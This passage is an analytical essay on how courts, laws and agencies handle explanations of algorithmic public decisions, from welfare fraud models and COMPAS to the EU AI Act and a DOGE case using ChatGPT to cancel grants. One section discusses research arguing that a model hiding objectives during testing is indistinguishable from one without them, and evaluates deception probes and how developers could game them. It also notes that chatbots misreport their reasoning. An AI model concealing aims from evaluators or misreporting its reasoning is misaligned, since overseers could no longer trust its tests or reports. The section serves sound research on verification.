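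Rotterdam's training data came from random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode. The city would not say which of these sources had put each person in the data. Lighthouse Reports therefore had good reason to suspect this kind of distortion, but could not show which groups it affected.

Random investigations solve much of this problem because they also reach people with low scores. The advisory commission recommended combining them with other methods of selection. However, they burden many people who have done nothing wrong, about 790 of every 1,000 investigated at Rotterdam's rate. An office can reduce this burden as Amsterdam did, by having experts re-examine existing files without consequences for the applicants. This works only if the experts don't see the scores and also check unflagged files.

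Researchers also see an unusual selection of systems. Rotterdam attracted attention because it released its model, not because the model was especially new. Amsterdam complied with a records request immediately, and Lighthouse Reports thought this was because the city had taken such care. The known cases could look better than average because cities with something to hide have more reason to refuse requests, or worse because journalists have more reason to pursue systems they suspect of causing harm. Nobody can tell from these cases how often public systems discriminate.

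Even within one city, it is hard to tell which change produced which result. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only about 70 per cent of the inputs in its 2017–2018 model remained in the version the journalists tested. Amsterdam's pilot came after the reweighting and involved new applicants, real consequences and a different working procedure. If Amsterdam had randomly assigned half of the incoming applications to caseworkers and half to the model, it could have compared the two under the same conditions. A third group, screened by the model as it was before reweighting, would have shown whether the reweighting caused the reversal.

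## What courts and laws require to be explained, and whether they should

Both Dutch cities gave up their models without a court order. Elsewhere, people have sued over automated decisions, and judges have had to decide how much an agency must reveal about the system it used.

### Secret scores in three courts

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, and the judge referred to his COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison and five under supervision. Busuioc (2020) points out in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that neither the judge nor Loomis knew how COMPAS had calculated the score, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.

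In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the judge's use of the score had not violated Loomis's right to due process, because he could check the facts behind it, which came from public records and his own answers, and because the score was only one of the things the judge had considered. But the court required future scores to carry written warnings, including that the maker does not reveal how it weighs the inputs and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

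A defendant who can check the inputs to COMPAS can correct an error in his number of convictions, but he can't object to the weight the program gives them. Judges receive warnings about the scores but can't work out from them how far to discount a particular score. A readable formula would have avoided both problems, and on the Florida records a formula with two inputs was as accurate as COMPAS.

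In 2017, a federal judge in Texas was more sympathetic to Houston's teachers. The school district rated them with a program called EVAAS, whose maker also kept its method secret, and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. The judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Their expert had seen some of the software under a confidentiality order but could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers it could not recalculate one person's score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

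The judge reasoned that if an agency can't treat people fairly while using a secret algorithm, it should drop the policy rather than make the algorithm's maker publish its method. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. Other courts don't have to follow this preliminary ruling, but its reasoning about errors is more convincing than the Wisconsin court's, because a program can miscalculate even when all its inputs are right.

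In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that let Dutch authorities combine records on the residents of chosen neighbourhoods and pick out people for fraud investigations. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the legislation violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges could not check how the model worked or rule out that it singled people out for being poor or having a migrant background. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The government did not appeal.

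All three disputes were mainly about secrecy. None of these courts asked for an explanation of a neural network's internal computations, and a simple formula would have led to the same complaints if its owner had refused to disclose it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's highest court has since specified in more detail what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

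An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough, but she could not get the ruling enforced. A second court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. He listed the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, he also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The court then referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025.

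In its judgment in CK's case, available on BAILII, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

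According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the case, CK must be able to understand both which of her data the company used and how it used them. One passage of the judgment mentions only which data. The release isn't binding, but the right to know the procedure "actually applied" leads to much the same result.

Those words also make faithfulness a legal matter. Suppose an office sends a claimant the output of a tool such as LIME, and it misdescribes how the model treats cases like hers. The letter may be short and clear, but it doesn't describe the procedure the office applied. The judges did not discuss such tools, so this is an inference from their wording. A single counterfactual might not be enough either, since it can be true and still leave out other facts that affected the decision.

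The Austrian court was mainly concerned with how CK could tell whether an explanation was true, since the company's earlier account seemed to contradict the decision. The Court of Justice ruled that she can see her personal data and check that they are correct, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the assessment it gave the phone operator differed from the score it gave her. The Court did not grant her everything on the expert's list. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much to pass on. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally refused access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

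This division of labour is sensible because CK could do little with a formula and thousands of strangers' scores, while a regulator could use them to recalculate her result, though it would need staff who can do that. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had written to the trade association for financial service providers to point out the duties around credit scoring.

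The ruling covers only fully automated decisions. Busuioc objected in 2020 that this limit left out most high-stakes public decisions, since an official usually has the last word. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it ruled in SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a decision signed by an official may still count as automated if the official almost always follows the score. It is less clear whether a flag that only leads to an investigation, as in Rotterdam, would count.

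### When the prompt is enough

In the humanities grants case, the court didn't need a technical explanation. In early 2025, two staff members arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how they fed descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They adopted its answers when cancelling more than 1,400 grants. One was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, which ChatGPT had flagged because the event affected black civil rights. ChatGPT's whole analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on local policy was "#DEI".

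In May 2026, a federal court found the grant cancellations unconstitutional. It ruled that the government had violated freedom of speech by punishing ideas it disliked, and equal protection by cancelling grants because they mentioned a particular race or sex. The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers only provided context. The court rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, then used the answers as its justification.

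The reasons ChatGPT gave may not have matched its internal computations, since chatbots often misreport how they reached an answer. This made no difference to the ruling, because the government had adopted those reasons as its own. The prompt also contained the unlawful criterion, so even a perfect account of the model's computations could not have made the decisions lawful. A case with a neutral prompt would be harder. If staff had asked only which grants were poor value, and ChatGPT had marked down projects about black history, the challengers would have needed to rerun it on altered descriptions to discover this.

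### A simple check that counted gifts as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays about 8 million people R370 a month. Officials check applicants' bank accounts and government records against an income limit. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes problems that don't depend on machine learning, though it presents the case as a warning about AI. For example, the bank check could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for someone else.

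With an income limit of R624 a month, someone whose sister sends her R700 to buy groceries for their mother could lose the grant. The agency could explain this refusal completely in one sentence, but the refusal would still be wrong. The applicant needs a better definition of income and a chance to show where the money went, but the rules barred new evidence on appeal. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Where social and economic justice meet* adds that officials checked eligibility against outdated databases.

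In April 2022, new rules made applications online only and gave the bank check priority over other records. According to the High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley says the number of successful applicants fell from 16 million to 5.6 million and attributes this to the digital process. He appears to compare applications with approvals, and the income limit also fell that month, from R595 to R350. The figures therefore can't show how many people the automated checks wrongly excluded.

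In January 2025, the High Court struck down several of the rules. It ruled that the online-only applications, the flawed bank and database checks, and an appeals process that repeated those checks were unconstitutional, according to the news site allAfrica. The government appealed. allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and the government warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment. The government was still waiting for the ruling when it later told Parliament it could not finalise its plans for permanent income support, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

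### Duties in force and duties still to come

Few claimants can afford to sue, so it matters more to most of them what an office must tell them without a lawsuit. That varies by country and by how much an official took part in the decision:

| Rules | Decisions covered | What an affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Significant decisions by automated means alone, including some scores that others rely on | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied |
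| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions that use the output of a high-risk system, even if an official makes them | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK data protection law | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, and human review |
| US federal memorandum | High-impact uses of AI by federal agencies | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
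| Canadian federal directive | Administrative decisions that a system makes or helps an official make | An explanation, with stricter duties when more is at stake |

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems for making decisions about public benefits, school admissions and policing as high-risk. Under Article 13, suppliers must make such a system transparent enough for the office using it to interpret its output, and provide instructions that cover its accuracy and known limits. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.

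Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. A benefits office should therefore plan for the earlier date. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 13 and 14, so the delay may not cover it, and an office should take legal advice before assuming that it can refuse requests for explanations until December 2027.

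In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier to take fully automated decisions, but kept the safeguards in the table. In 2020, the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, published non-binding guidance called *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. It distinguishes the reasons for a decision from information about who is responsible, what data they used, and how they checked fairness, safety and effects on people. It advises organisations to use black-box models only if they have considered the risks and can supplement the models with suitable explanation tools.

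Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires American federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and train its operators. The memorandum relies more on testing and appeals than on explaining outputs. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to what a claimant would want, because it covers systems that only assist an official. Canadian departments must also secure the right to examine and test a supplier's software when an audit or court case requires it, which solves by contract a problem that Houston's teachers had to take to court.

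### Do laws ask for proof that nobody can give?

The duties described so far mostly concern decisions about individuals. Other laws deal with the most capable general-purpose models, which might pursue hidden aims or help someone cause a catastrophe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these laws rely on tests of outputs for claims that such tests can't support. Tests can show that a model has an ability, or measure bias and robustness, but they cannot establish that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

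The logic is sound and resembles Santos-Grueiro's theorem about models that recognise tests. The claim about laws is weaker. For each law, Seth and Sankarapu compare the access implied by the evidence it accepts with the access independent evaluators usually get, and call the difference the "audit gap". They found gaps in all seven main cases. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, did worst and Singapore's AI Verify programme did best. But they checked only 4 of the 21 laws and policies in their full list against the primary text.

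Their measure also has problems. It ranks documents above behavioural access and below grey-box access on a single scale, although an evaluator can have a model's parameters without any of its documents. They also treat SB 53 inconsistently. Their table lists test results and documents as the evidence the law accepts, but a diagram places the law's requirements at grey-box access and beyond.

The inconsistency matters because a law that accepts a company's own tests and reports doesn't require proof that the model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may comply with a law even if nobody can independently verify its claims. They also note that California dropped an earlier bill's outside safety determinations and instead required disclosure and incident reports in SB 53. Their evidence therefore supports a narrower complaint, that politicians and the public may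 take compliance as stronger evidence of safety than it is. It would help if legal texts, as they propose, stated what behavioural tests can establish and set different standards for measurable abilities and for the absence of hidden properties.

Their third proposal is to add evidence from inside the model. In a pilot, a developer would support a claim with a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would try to reproduce all three in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, even if it was a failure. The probe would need an AUC of at least 0.95 on new cases. They expect probes and activation patching to be feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest models.

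The pilot would test only claims that the evaluator can check on a set of cases with known answers, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Nobody has such a set for checking that a model has no unknown objective, so the pilot leaves out the kind of claim that Seth and Sankarapu consider hardest to verify. They cite a probe that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, then out of 100,000 responses the probe would correctly flag 95 to 99 and wrongly flag about 999. It would help evaluators choose which responses to examine, but it would not show that deception was absent, especially of a kind missing from its training examples.

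Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind audit in which access to internals seemed to help, but such audits have given mixed results. They acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability can't yet close the gap, and say that governments should narrow the claims they ask for if the pilot fails. It would be safer to narrow those claims now and widen them if better evidence arrives.

For public offices, the more pressing gap is in Article 14, because the AI Act does not define how faithful an explanation must be for an official to interpret an output correctly, as Seth and Sankarapu note. A supplier could give a hospital heatmaps and claim to have met the duty, although some heatmap methods produce nearly the same picture for a network with random parameters. A hospital should also ask for the results of tests such as comparing the heatmaps with those from a randomized network.

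### Reasons to require an explanation

People can't correct errors they don't know about. CK could hardly dispute a poor credit rating while the company was sending her a good one, and a teacher who suspects the district has credited her with another class's results needs to see which results it used. Successful challenges also help other people. Busuioc compares complaints to fire alarms because they alert an agency to faults that would otherwise continue. If 50 claimants show that a bank check counted loans as income, the agency can correct the rule for everyone.

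She also argues that agencies owe people reasons even when a decision is correct. In her account, officials are accountable if they must tell someone else what they did, justify it, and face consequences if the justification fails. Officials can't hand this duty to a supplier. The manager who buys a system must choose one that lets staff explain their decisions, and staff who rely on it must understand its main features and likely failings.

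Busuioc concludes that models for high-stakes public decisions should be neither secret nor too complex to interpret. Her argument is good for decisions that rely on tables of meaningful facts, but weaker for X-rays and free text, where even the best readable model may be much less accurate. Elsewhere she is more cautious and doubts that black-box models are justified when readable ones are available. That version is easier to defend, and a public agency could apply it by requiring the supplier of an opaque model to show what advantage it has over the best readable one.

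Outsiders can do some independent auditing of a secret model, so her view that they can't is too strong. She herself reports that ProPublica found patterns in COMPAS scores without the source code, by comparing the scores with later arrests. Such an audit can reveal unequal errors between groups, but it can't show why a particular defendant received a given score, so an agency that publishes good audits still owes the defendant the reasons for its decision.

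In experiments, explanations have often failed to make people better at rejecting wrong advice, so an agency should not count them as a safeguard against errors until it has tested them on its own staff. But a claimant, unlike the participants in those experiments, knows her own circumstances and has a strong motive to find the mistake.

### Medicines, judges and the demand for reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium stabilises mood for reasons that are still uncertain. Doctors often have to rely on evidence that a treatment works, because theories about why it works are incomplete or wrong. London thinks people should judge AI the same way, by testing it carefully for a specific use.

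An example from medicine supports his warning about plausible explanations. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. In a large trial in the 1980s, patients given either of two such drugs died more often than those given a placebo. An office that prefers a model because its explanations sound sensible could make the same mistake.

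The comparison with medicines supports using opaque systems only where the evidence for them is as good. Few public AI systems have been tested in anything like a randomised drug trial, or monitored after deployment as drugs are monitored for side effects after approval. London's own conditions are that a system be validated for a particular task and its other uses limited, which would rule out many systems that offices have bought because of a supplier's accuracy figure.

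A patient can usually refuse a drug, whereas an agency that stops someone's benefits exercises authority over her and must show that the law allows it. Evidence that a program is accurate on average can't show that. London's argument therefore works better for a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor than for one that decides who loses benefits.

Other defenders of opaque systems point out that human decision-makers are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics often hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A judge's stated reasons, for example, may leave out prejudice or fatigue that she is unaware of. Amsterdam measured the biases of its caseworkers only when it began building a system to replace those workers.

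This is a good objection to demanding a complete account of a model's computations, but not to demanding reasons. When a judge writes that she refused a claim because the savings exceeded the limit, the claimant can dispute that with a bank statement, and a higher court can overturn the decision. The reason is useful even if it doesn't describe everything in the judge's mind, because she has to defend it. An office can take on the same duty by adopting a system's reasons as its own, and the humanities ruling suggests that a court may hold the office to those reasons.

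Algorithms warrant some extra scrutiny because a fault in a national system can affect millions of people in the same month, while a prejudiced official affects only the cases she handles. Algorithms are also easier to test than officials. An office can run a model twice on files that differ only in a claimant's surname, but an official given both files would probably remember the first.

### Gaming, confidentiality and systems forgone

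The Dutch government kept SyRI's indicators secret partly because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid them. The seriousness of this risk depends on which indicators the model uses. If the invented benefits office announced its late-filing rule, the 45 people who had committed fraud could file on time and avoid being flagged. If it announced the income rule, they would have to declare their income, which would end the fraud, or find work that doesn't appear in the tax record. The indicators that are easiest to game often have the weakest connection to wrongdoing, so a supplier's fear of gaming is also a reason to check the model for shortcuts.

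A tax office may have good reason to keep some rules secret, such as the exact amount that triggers an audit. It can still disclose what data it uses, tell people afterwards what raised their score, and let a court see the rest. It can also check some files at random, as the Dutch advisory commission recommended, since nobody can avoid a random check by learning the rules.

Developers could game a requirement for internal evidence too. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a company might train a model to produce the activations a probe detects without improving the model's behavior in use.

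Explanations can reveal a supplier's formula even if the office never publishes it. A weighted sum of seven inputs has eight unknown numbers: the seven weights and a baseline. Eight claimants with suitably varied records and exact scores could pool their letters and work them all out. This is a reason for a public office to buy or build a formula it is free to publish. Large opaque models are much harder to reconstruct from a few letters, though an auditor who can run many queries learns more. Other people's privacy is a stronger reason to limit disclosure than a supplier's secrecy. The list of scores that CK's expert wanted might have let CK verify her own result, but it would also have contained strangers' credit ratings, which is why the Court of Justice sent such material to regulators and courts.

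The greatest harm from a strict rule against uninterpretable models may be that it stops offices from introducing useful systems. It would keep an accurate image reader out of a public hospital even if trials showed that it saved lives. The rule would do less harm in welfare offices, at least on Rotterdam's figures. If the city's own evaluation was right, it would have found roughly 110 to 165 fewer violations a year, including honest mistakes, if it had replaced its model with random selection. An interpretable model might have found many of those violations too, and the city could have told each person it investigated why it had chosen them.
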